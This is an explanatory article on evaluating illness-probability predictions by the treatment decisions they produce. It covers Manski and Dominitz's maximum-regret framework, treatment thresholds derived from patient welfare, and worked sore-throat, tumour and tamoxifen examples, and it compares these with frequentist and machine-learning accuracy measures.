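# Judging Illness Predictions by the Treatment Decisions They Produce: Statistical Decision Theory, Maximum Regret and Prediction Accuracy

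## The clinical choice, and three ways to judge a prediction

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know whether the patient is ill. They work from an estimated probability of illness, which may come from a risk calculator, a study of similar patients or a computer model. Researchers in statistics, computer science and economics have developed ways to judge these estimates, but their methods can give different results. An estimate can score well by the usual standards and still lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

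Charles Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, illustrates the problem with a sore throat. The patient may have a streptococcal infection or only an irritated throat, and the doctor cannot yet tell which. She can prescribe an antibiotic at once, or advise the patient to rest and monitor their temperature until the throat culture result comes back. The antibiotic will make the illness milder if there is an infection and do no good if there is none, and it may cause side effects in either case.

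Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the two options surveillance (A) and aggressive treatment (B). He uses these terms for cases ranging from a course of pills to surgery on a tumour that may or may not be malignant. He assumes throughout that surveillance is better for a patient who turns out to be healthy and aggressive treatment is better for one who turns out to be ill. He also assumes that the doctor's choice doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, only how severe the illness becomes and which side effects the patient has. Decisions with this structure are also common outside medicine. Jeff Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, mention judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, police officers deciding whether to search someone, and lenders deciding whether to grant a loan.

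### What the doctor can know

The patients the doctor might have to treat, such as everyone who comes to a clinic like hers with a sore throat, form a *population*. Each patient has characteristics she can observe, such as age, temperature and whether there is a cough. Statisticians call these *covariates* and write them as x. Each patient also has an illness status, y, which equals 1 if the patient has the infection and 0 otherwise. The fraction of people with the same covariates who have the infection is the *conditional probability* of illness, P(y = 1 | x), or p_x for short. Two patients with the same x look identical to the doctor even if only one of them is infected, so p_x is the most she can learn about either of them until the culture comes back.

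But she does not know p_x. Researchers compute an *estimate* of it from a *sample*, a limited number of people from the population whose covariates and illness status they have recorded. Suppose that among patients with a certain set of covariates the infected share is 0.30. A researcher cultures 20 such patients, finds the infection in 8 and reports an estimate of 0.40. A colleague cultures 20 others, finds it in 5 and reports 0.25. Both worked correctly and sampled the same population, but their estimates differ because chance gave them different patients.

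An estimate like 0.40 is a *probabilistic* prediction. Researchers also make *yes-or-no* predictions, usually by picking a cut-off, often one half, and predicting "ill" for everyone whose probability is above it. This loses information. With a cut-off of one half, patients with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.45 are both classed as "not ill", yet a doctor might reasonably send the first home and treat the second. Choosing a cut-off also implies a judgement about treatment, even if the researcher does not intend one. For Manski, the best yes-or-no prediction is "ill" exactly when p_x is above the probability at which aggressive treatment becomes the better option. That threshold depends on how much the treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy, so it may not be one half.

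Suppose the treatment threshold for the sore throat is 0.35. The true probability of infection is 0.30, so the right choice is to wait for the culture. But a doctor who uses the first researcher's estimate of 0.40 will prescribe the antibiotic.

### Three ways to judge the estimate

Classical, or frequentist, statisticians judge an estimation method by how it would perform over repeated samples from the same population. The method here is to report the share of positive cultures. Over many samples of 20 patients, the reported shares average 0.30, which is correct, and a single share typically misses it by about 0.10. Statisticians often summarize this with the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, which is about 0.01 here. They can also compute a confidence interval from a single sample. For 8 infections among 20 patients, it runs from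 roughly 0.19 to 0.61. The interval shows the doctor how imprecise the estimate of 0.40 is, but she can't use it to decide what to prescribe, because it extends well to both sides of her threshold. Biostatisticians built most of the risk models of twentieth-century medicine this way, and Manski objects that they commonly treated prediction as an end in itself, when its purpose was to guide treatment.

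Machine learning researchers usually fit a model to one set of data, the training sample, and then score its predictions on a *test sample* not used in the fitting. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes two versions of this practice (OOS stands for "out of sample"). In K-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into K parts, fit the model K times, leaving out a different part each time, and average its scores on the omitted parts. In the "common task framework", competitors train on the same public data and a referee scores their entries on data they cannot see. Manski calls this *ex post* evaluation because it starts from one particular training sample and ignores the others that might have been drawn, whereas frequentists evaluate *ex ante*, before the sample is drawn.

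Suppose the researcher with the estimate of 0.40 tests it on ten more patients, three of whom have the infection. With a cut-off of one half, the prediction is "not infected" for all ten, which is wrong three times, so the *misclassification rate* is 30%. An estimate of 0.10 would give the same rate. The researcher can distinguish the two estimates by using the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for infected, 0 for not). This gap is 0.22 for the estimate of 0.40 and 0.25 for the estimate of 0.10, so 0.40 is better on this measure, where lower scores are better.

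A doctor who accepts the estimate of 0.40 prescribes the antibiotic to a group of patients who would on average do better to wait. A doctor who accepts the estimate of 0.10 correctly lets them wait, although her estimate is twice as far from the true probability. Decision theorists judge an estimate by consequences of this kind. Dominitz and Manski point out that a treatment error occurs only when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a larger gap between them does not necessarily make errors more common.

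Decision theorists, like frequentists, evaluate a procedure over all the samples that could have come up, because one unlucky sample is not much of a test. In the example, about 23% of samples of 20 contain 8 or more infections, and each time the doctor who trusts the estimate prescribes when she should wait. These mistakes do little harm, because at 0.30 the patients are close to the threshold where the two options are equally good. If the true probability were 0.60, the same doctor would wrongly make her patients wait in only about 2% of samples, but each mistake would do five times as much harm, since the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold. She does not know which of the two situations she is in. Decision theorists call each possible truth a *state of nature*. They work out how a rule performs in every state that they consider possible and then need a criterion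 for combining the results into one verdict. Manski favours maximum regret, which is roughly the most that a rule can lose in any of these states, on average over samples, relative to the treatment that a fully informed doctor would choose.

### How the three approaches came about

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out the classical theory of hypothesis testing in papers of 1928 and 1933. Under it, the researcher treats one hypothesis as the default, for instance that a new treatment is no better than the old one, and rejects it only on strong evidence. By convention, the probability of rejecting it when it is true may not exceed 5%.

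Abraham Wald recast this as a decision problem in 1939. If the point of a test is to choose between two actions, he reasoned, the test can be evaluated by how well the chosen actions turn out. He extended the idea to any *statistical decision function*, meaning a rule, fixed before the data arrive, that assigns an action to every possible data set. In 1945 he studied two ways to rank rules when one does better in some states of nature and another does better in others. A decision maker willing to put subjective probabilities on the states can average over them. Otherwise, the decision maker can choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest, a criterion called minimax. Wald gathered the theory into a book in 1950. Leonard Savage, who reviewed it in 1951, thought minimax "ultrapessimistic." He suggested comparing how a rule does in each state with the best possible result in that state,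 then picking the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. This criterion is now called minimax regret.

Economists did not take up Wald's statistical decision theory for a long time. In a paper on Wald and Trygve Haavelmo, who gave econometrics its probabilistic foundations in the early 1940s, Manski recounts that econometricians turned instead to identification, estimation and statistical inference. In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the treatment threshold in 1975 for a doctor who already knows the probability of illness. Medical researchers kept estimating such probabilities, mostly with fairly simple parametric models such as the logit, which Joseph Berkson had introduced in 1944.

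The statistician Leo Breiman broke with that tradition in 2001, when he argued that models should be judged by their accuracy on test sets. Dominitz and Manski say that computer scientists have since widely adopted this practice, including those who predict illness for clinicians, often with algorithms whose statistical properties are poorly understood. By 2020 the statistician Bradley Efron was complaining that prediction contests were a poor substitute for a theory of optimal prediction, which he thought did not yet exist.

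Manski answered Efron that it did exist, and that Wald had supplied it. Manski and other econometricians had been applying maximum regret to treatment choice since the early 2000s, largely with data from randomized trials. In 2018 he took up the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment for a doctor with partial knowledge of the illness probability and no sample data. His October 2021 working paper, *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski 2021), added sample data. He asked how well a doctor does if she estimates the illness probability from a sample and then acts as if the estimate were exact. He called this "as-if optimization"; others call it a *plug-in* rule. The final text followed in July 2022 and appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Econometrics* (Manski 2023).

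Dominitz, an economist now at Rice University, then wrote two more papers with him. In the 2024 paper, written for machine-learning researchers, they presented Wald's theory as a more thorough kind of out-of-sample test, one that covers all possible training samples, all the populations that might have produced them and all the populations to which someone might apply the predictions. In the second, from December 2025 and revised in July 2026, they moved from a single patient to a population of patients with different covariates, which is how a panel writing clinical guidelines would see the problem. They also dropped the assumption that the decision maker applies the textbook threshold, because a prediction model with the wrong form may lead to better treatment when paired with a different threshold.

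### The claim

In Manski's view, the two established approaches address prediction for decision making only indirectly, one through classical statistical theory and the other through accuracy in test samples. He writes in the 2022 paper, "Neither approach is satisfactory. Statistical decision theory provides a coherent, generally applicable methodology."

The argument makes two claims, and a reader could accept one without the other. The first is that the usual scores can mislead a doctor. The invented sore-throat figures show that this is possible, but not how often it happens with real models and diseases, or how much it harms patients. The second is that prediction rules should be judged by their maximum regret. To compute it, the doctor has to put a number on how bad the side effects are compared with the untreated disease, and someone has to specify which illness probabilities are possible.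 Even then, she may doubt that a rule should be judged by its worst case, particularly if she has good reason to think that case unlikely.

Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the theory is simple in the abstract but often requires demanding computation, and they write in their 2024 paper that hardly anyone applies minimax regret in practice. The next sections test both claims, beginning with the number that the doctor has to supply.

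## How patient welfare fixes the treatment threshold

The doctor with the sore-throat patient has four outcomes to compare, because she can wait or prescribe and the patient can be infected or not. Suppose she scores the patient's welfare in each, counting everything that matters to the patient, such as the length of the illness and any upset stomach from the antibiotic.

| | Not infected (y = 0) | Infected (y = 1) |
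|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (A) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Aggressive treatment (B) | 0.93 | 0.73 |

A patient without the infection loses 0.07 by taking the antibiotic, and a patient with it gains 0.13. Call these the harm and the gain. If a fraction p of patients like this one have the infection, then prescribing for all of them gives an average gain of 0.13 × p and an average harm of 0.07 × (1 − p). Prescribing is better when the gain is larger. In symbols, with U(A,0) for the welfare of a healthy patient under surveillance and so on for the other three outcomes, B beats A when

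p × [U(B,1) − U(A,1)] > (1 − p) × [U(A,0) − U(B,0)]

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

t* = harm / (harm + gain) = [U(A,0) − U(B,0)] / {[U(A,0) − U(B,0)] + [U(B,1) − U(A,1)]}

Here t* = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35, the threshold in the earlier sore-throat example. At an infection probability of 0.30, waiting gives an average welfare of 0.88 and prescribing gives 0.87. At 0.60, waiting gives 0.76 and prescribing gives 0.81.

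The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to gain. If the doctor doubled all four scores, or added the same amount to each, the threshold would stay at 0.35. The conventional cut-off of 0.5 is correct only if the harm and the gain are equal.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this formula in 1975, and Dominitz and Manski know of no earlier derivation. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the two physicians added a third option, which is to order a test first. The doctor then has two thresholds. She withholds treatment without testing below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result between them. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment. Manski's sore-throat example needs only one threshold because the surveillance option already includes the throat culture.

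The computer scientist Charles Elkan derived the same formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) while studying how a program should label cases when some mistakes are worse than others. A bank, for instance, may be right to refuse a large credit card payment even if it is probably legitimate. Elkan requires that in each state the wrong label be worse than the right one, and Manski makes the same assumption about his two options. If the assumption fails for a group of patients, that group has no threshold. For example, an antibiotic that helped the infected and harmed no one would be worth giving at any probability of infection above zero.

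### When treatment neutralizes the disease

The formula becomes simpler if patients who receive aggressive treatment end up equally well off whether or not they had the disease. Manski's example is surgery on a small tumour that may be malignant. If the operation always removes the cancer, what remains is the burden of the surgery itself, which is the same for everyone. The two scores for aggressive treatment then collapse into one, U_B. Set the welfare of surveillance at 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one. The harm of operating on a healthy patient is 1 − U_B, the gain from operating on an ill one is U_B, and the two add up to 1. So

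t* = 1 − U_B

Suppose U_B is 0.9, meaning that surgery lowers the patient's welfare by a tenth of the difference between being healthy and having an untreated cancer. The threshold is then 0.10. For a patient whose tumour has a 4% chance of being malignant, waiting gives an average welfare of 0.96 and surgery gives 0.90, so the doctor should wait. At 15%, waiting gives 0.85, so she should operate, and the choice is the same at 80%.

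The doctor therefore needs to know only which side of 0.10 the probability is on, which helps because medical evidence often does not support an exact figure. *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2018) describes a hypothetical patient who is told her chance of developing a disease is "20 to 40 percent". With a threshold of 0.10, that range is as useful as an exact number, because all of it is above the threshold. With the sore-throat threshold of 0.35, it leaves the doctor undecided. A much narrower range, say 9% to 12%, would leave the surgeon undecided too, because it includes 0.10.

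### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption, that treatment does not change whether the patient has the disease, is safe in diagnosis. It fails in prevention, where treatment is meant to stop the disease from developing. Manski showed in 2018 that t* = 1 − U_B still works if treatment prevents every case, as long as p is the probability of illness under surveillance. If treatment prevents only some cases, the doctor also needs to know the probability of illness with treatment.

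Tamoxifen, a drug that some healthy women take to lower their risk of breast cancer, reduced invasive cancers by 49% in a large trial. Suppose its side effects lower a woman's welfare by 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the drug prevented every cancer, it would be worth taking at any risk above 1%. Since it prevents about half of them, the break-even risk is 0.01 / 0.49, or just over 2%. A doctor who assumed that tamoxifen neutralized the disease would set her threshold at about half of what it should be.

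The second assumption is that the doctor wants to maximize average welfare among patients who look alike to her. If she cared more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average, she would operate on some patients with less than a 10% chance of cancer. Averages also hide differences in patients' preferences, as one patient may dread surgery far more than another with the same age and scan. The calculation also counts only the patient being treated. Manski states this assumption in the 2018 paper and says it is realistic for diseases that do not spread. Strep throat spreads, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, so a public health official might choose a different threshold from a doctor considering only her patient. A hospital with too few surgeons would need a higher threshold for surgery.

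The third assumption, that the doctor knows the welfare scores, is the hardest to satisfy.

### Where the welfare scores come from

Health economists estimate such scores from surveys. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes a person's health by five levels of difficulty in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety. In a *discrete-choice experiment*, people read descriptions of two health states and pick the one they would rather be in. Economists use many such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each problem, then place every state on a scale where full health scores 1 and a state as bad as being dead scores 0.

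Calculating U_B requires combining the survey scores with data on how treatment turns out. If 95% of surgical patients recover to a state that scores 0.92, and 5% have complications and end up at 0.52, the average score is 0.90.

The shortcut t* = 1 − U_B holds only if an untreated patient with the disease scores 0, which on the survey scale is a state as bad as death. Most diseases are milder. Suppose an untreated patient with the disease scores 0.80, a healthy one scores 1 and a treated one scores 0.98. The harm of treatment is 0.02 and the difference between health and untreated illness is 0.20, so the threshold is 0.02/0.20, again 0.10. A doctor who put the raw score of 0.98 into the shortcut would get a threshold of 0.02 and would treat many patients who should wait.

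Elkan warns against a related mistake, scoring different outcomes against different baselines. In a well-known data set on German loan applicants, the cost of refusing a good customer was 1 and the cost of refusing a bad one was 0, although a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash either way. The mistake does not change the threshold, because the threshold depends only on the difference between the two options in each state. But using those costs to add up the bank's total gains or losses would give the wrong answer.

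Survey scores are estimates, and the people who answer may not value health as a particular patient does. Dominitz and Manski handle this by rearranging the rule. Aggressive treatment is better when p is above 1 − U_B, or equivalently when p + U_B is above 1, so an error in U_B matters as much as an equal error in p. Suppose the surgeon estimates p at 0.15 and U_B at 0.90. The sum is 1.05, so she operates. If p is right but U_B is really 0.82, the true sum is 0.97, and the patient's expected welfare would have been 0.03 higher with waiting. Errors can also cancel out, for example if she overestimates the probability and underestimates the welfare of surgery.

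The decision maker in this version uses data to estimate both quantities, adds the estimates and compares the sum with a threshold. Dominitz and Manski allow this threshold to differ from 1 because both estimates may be wrong. They set out the maximum-regret problem for this case but report no calculations. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) addresses the same difficulty in machine learning, describing methods that Elkan and B. Zadrozny had developed to estimate both the probabilities and the costs for each case.

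### The thresholds that guidelines use

In practice, a panel of experts often chooses the threshold. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute offers an online tool that estimates a woman's risk of developing invasive breast cancer within five years. It uses eight characteristics, including her age, past biopsies and the number of close relatives who have had the disease. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, recommends annual surveillance for women whose estimated risk is below 1.7%, and some form of preventive treatment for women above it. By the formula, this threshold is right if preventive treatment harms a woman who would never have developed cancer about 1/58 as much as it benefits one who would.

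Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for the 1.7% threshold in the network's documentation. They also think it curious that the threshold is the same for all women, since a woman's age and other illnesses may affect how much she loses from either kind of mistake.

The figure seems to come from a clinical trial. *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998) reports on 13,388 women who took either the drug or a placebo. Women aged 60 or over could join whatever their estimated risk, while most of those aged 35 to 59 needed a five-year risk of at least 1.66%, about the risk of an average woman of 60. The researchers picked the number to decide who could enter the trial, and they could not have derived it from the balance of benefits and harms, which the trial was designed to measure.

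When the results came in, the National Cancer Institute sponsored a workshop on how to counsel women about tamoxifen. *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer* (1999) then offered tools for identifying the women who would gain more than they lost. Age mattered a great deal. *Breast Cancer Medications for Risk Reduction* (2002), from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, gives estimates by age and family history. A woman of 45 with a family history of breast cancer and a woman of 75 without one both have an estimated five-year risk of 1.6%. Out of 1,000 women in either group who take tamoxifen for five years, about 8 avoid an invasive breast cancer. In the younger group, the drug causes one or two endometrial cancers, one stroke and one or two blood clots in the lungs. In the older group, it causes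 22 endometrial cancers, 20 strokes and 18 clots in the lungs, although it also prevents 15 hip fractures. No single cut-off for cancer risk can suit both groups, because their risk is the same but the drug does much more harm in the older group.

The USPSTF's later recommendation, *Breast Cancer Medications for Risk Reduction* (2013), took account of this and used modelling to estimate that women are more likely to benefit once their five-year risk reaches 3%. A 3% cut-off implies that the harm is about 1/32 of the gain, nearly twice the ratio implied by 1.7%.

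The American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2019 guideline, *Use of Endocrine Therapy for Breast Cancer Risk Reduction* (Visvanathan, Fabian and colleagues, 2019), goes further, stating that there is "no single absolute or relative risk threshold" for considering these drugs. It explains that 1.66% was an entry rule for trials, and that the women who joined one of them had an average risk of 4.03%. It would give women under 60 the option of a drug at a risk of 3%. It finds the balance less clear for women in their sixties with the same risk, because serious side effects are more common at that age. It would offer a drug to women aged 70 or older only if they are active, have a risk of roughly 1% a year or more and have a life expectancy of at least ten years. It advises against tamoxifen for anyone who has had a stroke or a deep vein thrombosis, which amounts to setting a threshold probability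 of 1 for these women.

This answers much of Dominitz and Manski's complaint, at least for one of the two organizations, because they cite the society's 2009 guideline and not the 2019 update. Still, Visvanathan and colleagues argue from counts of cancers and side effects without putting them on a common welfare scale, and their recommendations on three of the four drugs still use the old figure of 1.66% as the risk at which a doctor should discuss the drug with the patient. A low cut-off is easier to defend for a conversation than for a prescription, since talking is a small burden and lets the patient say how she feels about the side effects.

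Dominitz and Manski give colorectal cancer screening as an example of better practice. They cite a 2024 review by the physicians S. G. Patel and J. A. Dominitz (not the economist), whose age-specific advice implies a higher threshold at 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75, and a threshold of 1 after 85, when no estimated risk would justify screening. The threshold rises with age because a polyp usually takes many years to become a cancer, an old person may well die of something else first, and complications are more common in the elderly. In the formula, the gain shrinks with age while the harm grows. If the gain halves and the harm doubles, the ratio of harm to gain quadruples.

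Doctors should not necessarily set their own threshold for each patient. Manski notes that a doctor could do so, and could consider facts that the breast cancer tool leaves out, such as heavy drinking or cancer in second-degree relatives. But psychologists have found for decades that statistical formulas predict illness better than clinicians do, even when the clinicians have more information. Those studies compared predictions of illness and did not test how well doctors judge what their patients want, which doctors also need to know to set a threshold. As of 2018, Manski knew of no evidence on whether women do better when doctors follow the breast cancer guidelines or use their own judgement.

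## How maximum regret is defined and computed

Suppose the sore-throat doctor, whose threshold is 0.35, has a sample of 20 cultures from patients similar to hers. She adopts the plug-in rule and will prescribe the antibiotic if more than 35% of the cultures, meaning 8 or more, are positive. Wald's framework lets her rate this rule with a single number before she sees any results.

### Wald's framework

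The decision maker starts with the *state space*, the set of states of nature she thinks possible. Here each state is a value of the illness probability p. If she knows nothing about p, the state space is every number from 0 to 1. If earlier studies have convinced her that p lies between 20% and 40%, it is that range. If the true value lies outside the state space, the calculation will not reveal the error.

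For each state she then needs the *sampling distribution*, which gives the chance of every sample she might draw if that state were the true one. For N patients drawn at random it is the binomial distribution. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so a sample comes down to the number n who are ill, and its probability is

f(n; p, N) = N! / [n! (N − n)!] × pⁿ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

Her statistical decision function assigns surveillance to n = 0 through 7 and the antibiotic to n = 8 through 20. Wald's definition covers any such assignment, sensible or not. The rule doesn't have to estimate anything, so "always prescribe" is also a decision function.

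*Expected welfare* is the average welfare that the rule produces in a given state over all possible samples. When p is 0.30, waiting gives welfare of 0.88 and prescribing gives 0.87. The rule wrongly prescribes in 23% of samples, so its expected welfare is 0.88 − 0.23 × 0.01, or about 0.878. When p is 0.60, the same calculation gives about 0.809. Wald averaged over samples, and nearly everyone has followed him. Dominitz and Manski mention a little-used alternative that uses a quantile of welfare across samples instead of the mean.

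A rule has one expected welfare for each state. If one rule's expected welfare is at least as high as another's in every state and higher in at least one, the other rule is *inadmissible*. Manski and Tetenov (2015) describe Wald's procedure in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*. The decision maker specifies the state space, discards the inadmissible rules, and applies some criterion to those that remain.

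Discarding inadmissible rules does not narrow the doctor's choice much. For example, "always prescribe" remains even though it ignores the data, because it makes no mistakes in any state above the threshold, where any rule that sometimes waits must make some. She therefore needs a criterion for choosing among the remaining rules.

### Three criteria

Write W(c, p) for the expected welfare of rule c when the illness probability is p. Under the Bayesian criterion, the doctor attaches a subjective weight π(p) to each state and picks the rule with the highest weighted average:

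choose c to maximize Σ π(p) × W(c, p)

With a continuous range of states, the sum becomes an integral. If she gives every value of p from 0 to 1 the same weight, her average belief about p after seeing n infections among N patients is (n + 1)/(N + 2), and she prescribes when that exceeds 0.35. With 20 cultures, she prescribes if there are at least 7 infections, compared with 8 under the plug-in rule.

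The *maximin* criterion, which is Wald's minimax stated for welfare instead of losses, uses no weights:

choose c to maximize the minimum over p of W(c, p)

Maximin can lead to odd decisions in this problem. Suppose that aggressive treatment neutralizes the disease and that any illness probability is possible. Treating everyone then yields U_B in every state. A rule that waits after even one of the possible samples yields less than U_B in the states above the threshold, where waiting is the wrong choice. So the doctor should treat everyone under maximin, whatever the data show, even when U_B is 0.05 and the treatment is almost as bad as the untreated disease. In a 2007 conference paper, the economist Jörg Stoye explains that this happens because maximin concentrates on states where outcomes are very bad, whether or not the decision maker's choice affects them.

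Savage's minimax regret uses the shortfall from the best possible result in each state:

choose c to minimize the maximum over p of [best(p) − W(c, p)]

Here best(p) is the welfare of the better treatment when the illness probability is p, and the difference in brackets is the expected regret. A state that is bad for everyone no longer dominates the comparison, because even a fully informed doctor would do badly in it.

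Dominitz and Manski also mention Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 proposal to weigh the best outcome against the worst, and mixed criteria for someone who can attach only rough probabilities to the states. Manski finds the Bayesian criterion appealing when there is a credible basis for the weights. Otherwise he prefers minimax regret, because a rule with small maximum regret is close to the best achievable in every state.

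Maximum regret is a score that can be computed for any given rule. The minimax-regret rule is the one with the lowest maximum regret among all possible rules, and finding it is usually much harder than computing the score for a single rule. Manski thinks that a simple rule with a small maximum regret may be good enough in practice, whether or not a better one exists. Manski and Tetenov call a rule ε-optimal if its maximum regret is at most some small number ε. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference between treatments that clinicians consider important. They cite a trial of blood-pressure drugs in which this difference was 15 percentage points in the share of patients reaching the target, and an ointment study in which it was 5 points in the infection rate.

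### Regret with two treatments

With only two treatments, expected regret has a simple form. In any state one treatment is better, and the rule picks the worse one in some fraction of samples, e. Its expected welfare is therefore

W = (1 − e) × (better) + e × (worse) = better − e × (better − worse)

Subtracting this from the better treatment's welfare leaves the expected regret, which is e × (better − worse). On Manski's scale, surveillance gives 1 − p on average and aggressive treatment gives U_B. The gap between them is |1 − p − U_B|, and since t* = 1 − U_B,

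expected regret = (probability of choosing wrongly) × |p − t*|

If treatment does not neutralize the disease, the gap is the sum of the harm and the gain, multiplied by |p − t*|. For the sore throat, that sum is 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.20. At p = 0.30 the gap is 0.20 × |0.30 − 0.35| = 0.01, the difference between 0.88 and 0.87. Dividing all the scores by 0.20 removes this factor without changing any decision, so the figures below leave it out.

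As the true probability of illness moves away from the treatment threshold, mistakes become less frequent but more harmful, so regret is usually largest at an intermediate distance.

### The algorithm

Dominitz and Manski set out the computation as a short recipe. Lay a grid of values over the state space. At each value, compute the distance from the threshold, find the probability that the rule chooses wrongly, and multiply the two. The largest product is the maximum regret. For the doctor's rule with 20 cultures, a coarse grid gives these results:

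| Illness probability p | Distance from 0.35 | Probability of wrong choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.228 | 0.011 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.416 | 0.021 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.132 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

When p is below the threshold, 8 or more infections lead to the wrong choice, and when p is above it, 7 or fewer do. The third column adds up the binomial probabilities of those outcomes. The largest product on this grid is 0.021, but the peak falls between two grid points. A finer grid with steps of 0.01 gives a maximum of 0.025, at p = 0.44.

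The doctor's rule errs more toward waiting than toward prescribing, so she might lower the cut-off to 7 infections, as the Bayesian with equal weights would. This would reduce the maximum regret to about 0.022 and move the worst state to p = 0.27. The improvement is small, but it shows that acting on the raw sample share may not be the best use of the data, even when the sample is random and the share is an unbiased estimate.

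Maximum regret also depends on the state space. If the doctor is sure that p is between 20% and 40%, the state p = 44% is excluded, and the maximum regret of her original rule is 0.021, reached at p = 40%.

Binomial sums are enough when the data are a simple count. For estimates from a more complicated method, the analyst can approximate the error probability by simulation. For each state, a computer draws thousands of samples, applies the rule to each, and records how often the rule picks the wrong treatment. Manski used 20,000 samples per state for some of his calculations, which gives the simulated error probability a standard error of at most 0.0035. The standard error of the regret is even smaller, because regret is the error probability multiplied by the distance from the threshold.

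Litvin and Manski (2021), in *Evaluating the maximum regret of statistical treatment rules with sample data*, implemented this procedure as a command for the statistics package Stata. The user specifies a rule, a sample size and any limits on the state space, and the program returns the maximum regret and the state that produces it. It takes no data, because the calculation covers all the samples that might arise. They wrote it for a harder problem than the sore throat example, in which people in the study may have chosen their own treatment and the researcher never sees how they would have fared under the other one. A state in that problem consists of five probabilities instead of one, and a grid with 50 values for each would contain over 300 million states, so computation limits the method.

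### From no data to three observations

Very small samples make the logic easier to follow. Suppose U_B is 1/2, so the threshold is also 1/2, and the illness probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

Without data, the doctor can only choose one treatment for everyone, and her maximum regret is 1/2 whichever she chooses. If she always waits, the worst state is p = 1, where all her patients are ill and each loses 1/2. If she always treats, the worst state is p = 0, where none are ill and each also loses 1/2.

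She can halve this by flipping a coin for each patient. The coin carries no information about the illness, but she is wrong only half the time in every state, so her expected regret is at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In his proofs, Stoye treats the minimax-regret rule as the best strategy in an imaginary game against Nature, which picks the state that maximizes the decision maker's regret. Nature can make everyone ill if the doctor always waits, but no state makes her wrong more than half the time if she flips a coin.

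Suppose she now observes one patient, then treats if that patient was ill and waits if not. When p is below 1/2, she errs if the observed patient was ill, which has probability p, so the expected regret is (1/2 − p) × p. This is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals 1/16. When p is above 1/2, the expected regret is (p − 1/2) × (1 − p), and by symmetry its largest value is also 1/16, at p = 3/4. A single observation therefore cuts the maximum regret from 1/4 to 1/16.

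Adding a second observation increases maximum regret in this example. The sample share is now 0, 1/2 or 1. Manski's plug-in rule chooses surveillance when the estimate equals the threshold, so the doctor treats only if both patients were ill. If p is below 1/2, this extra caution helps her patients, and the expected regret is (1/2 − p) × p², which never exceeds 0.019. If p is above 1/2, she wrongly waits unless both patients were ill, and the expected regret is (p − 1/2) × (1 − p²). This is largest at about p = 0.77, where it equals 0.27 × 0.41, or 0.110. At the same p, a doctor who had observed only one patient would wrongly wait in 23% of samples instead of 41%. The second observation makes overtreatment rarer but undertreatment more common, and maximum regret depends only on whichever causes the larger expected regret.

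The harm comes from how the rule handles ties. If one patient was ill and the other was not, the data favour neither treatment, but the plug-in rule always chooses waiting. If the doctor flips a coin to break ties instead, her error probability for p below 1/2 is p² (both ill) plus half of 2p(1 − p) (a tie that the coin resolves wrongly). This sum equals p, the error probability with one observation, so the maximum regret returns to 0.0625.

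When the threshold is 1/2 and the doctor flips a coin for ties, an even sample of N patients gives the same maximum regret as an odd sample of N − 1. Suppose she instead discards one patient at random from the even sample and follows the majority of the rest. If the sample was tied, she is equally likely to discard an ill patient or a healthy one, so her decision is still a coin flip. If it was not tied, the majority led by at least two, and losing one patient cannot reverse it.

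| Patients observed | Maximum regret, ties go to surveillance | Maximum regret, coin decides ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.0085 |

With three observations, the doctor treats if at least two patients were ill, and the maximum regret is about 0.044, reached at p = 0.32 and p = 0.68. With four observations and ties going to surveillance, it rises to 0.070, which is higher than with a single observation. With 100 observations, ties are fairly rare and the tie-breaking rule makes little difference.

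*Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) reports the same pattern for the related problem of choosing between two treatments whose success rates are both unknown. If outcomes are success or failure and the trial gives each treatment to the same number of patients, the minimax-regret rule picks the treatment with more successes and splits ties evenly. Stoye writes that "learning only occurs with every other sample point."

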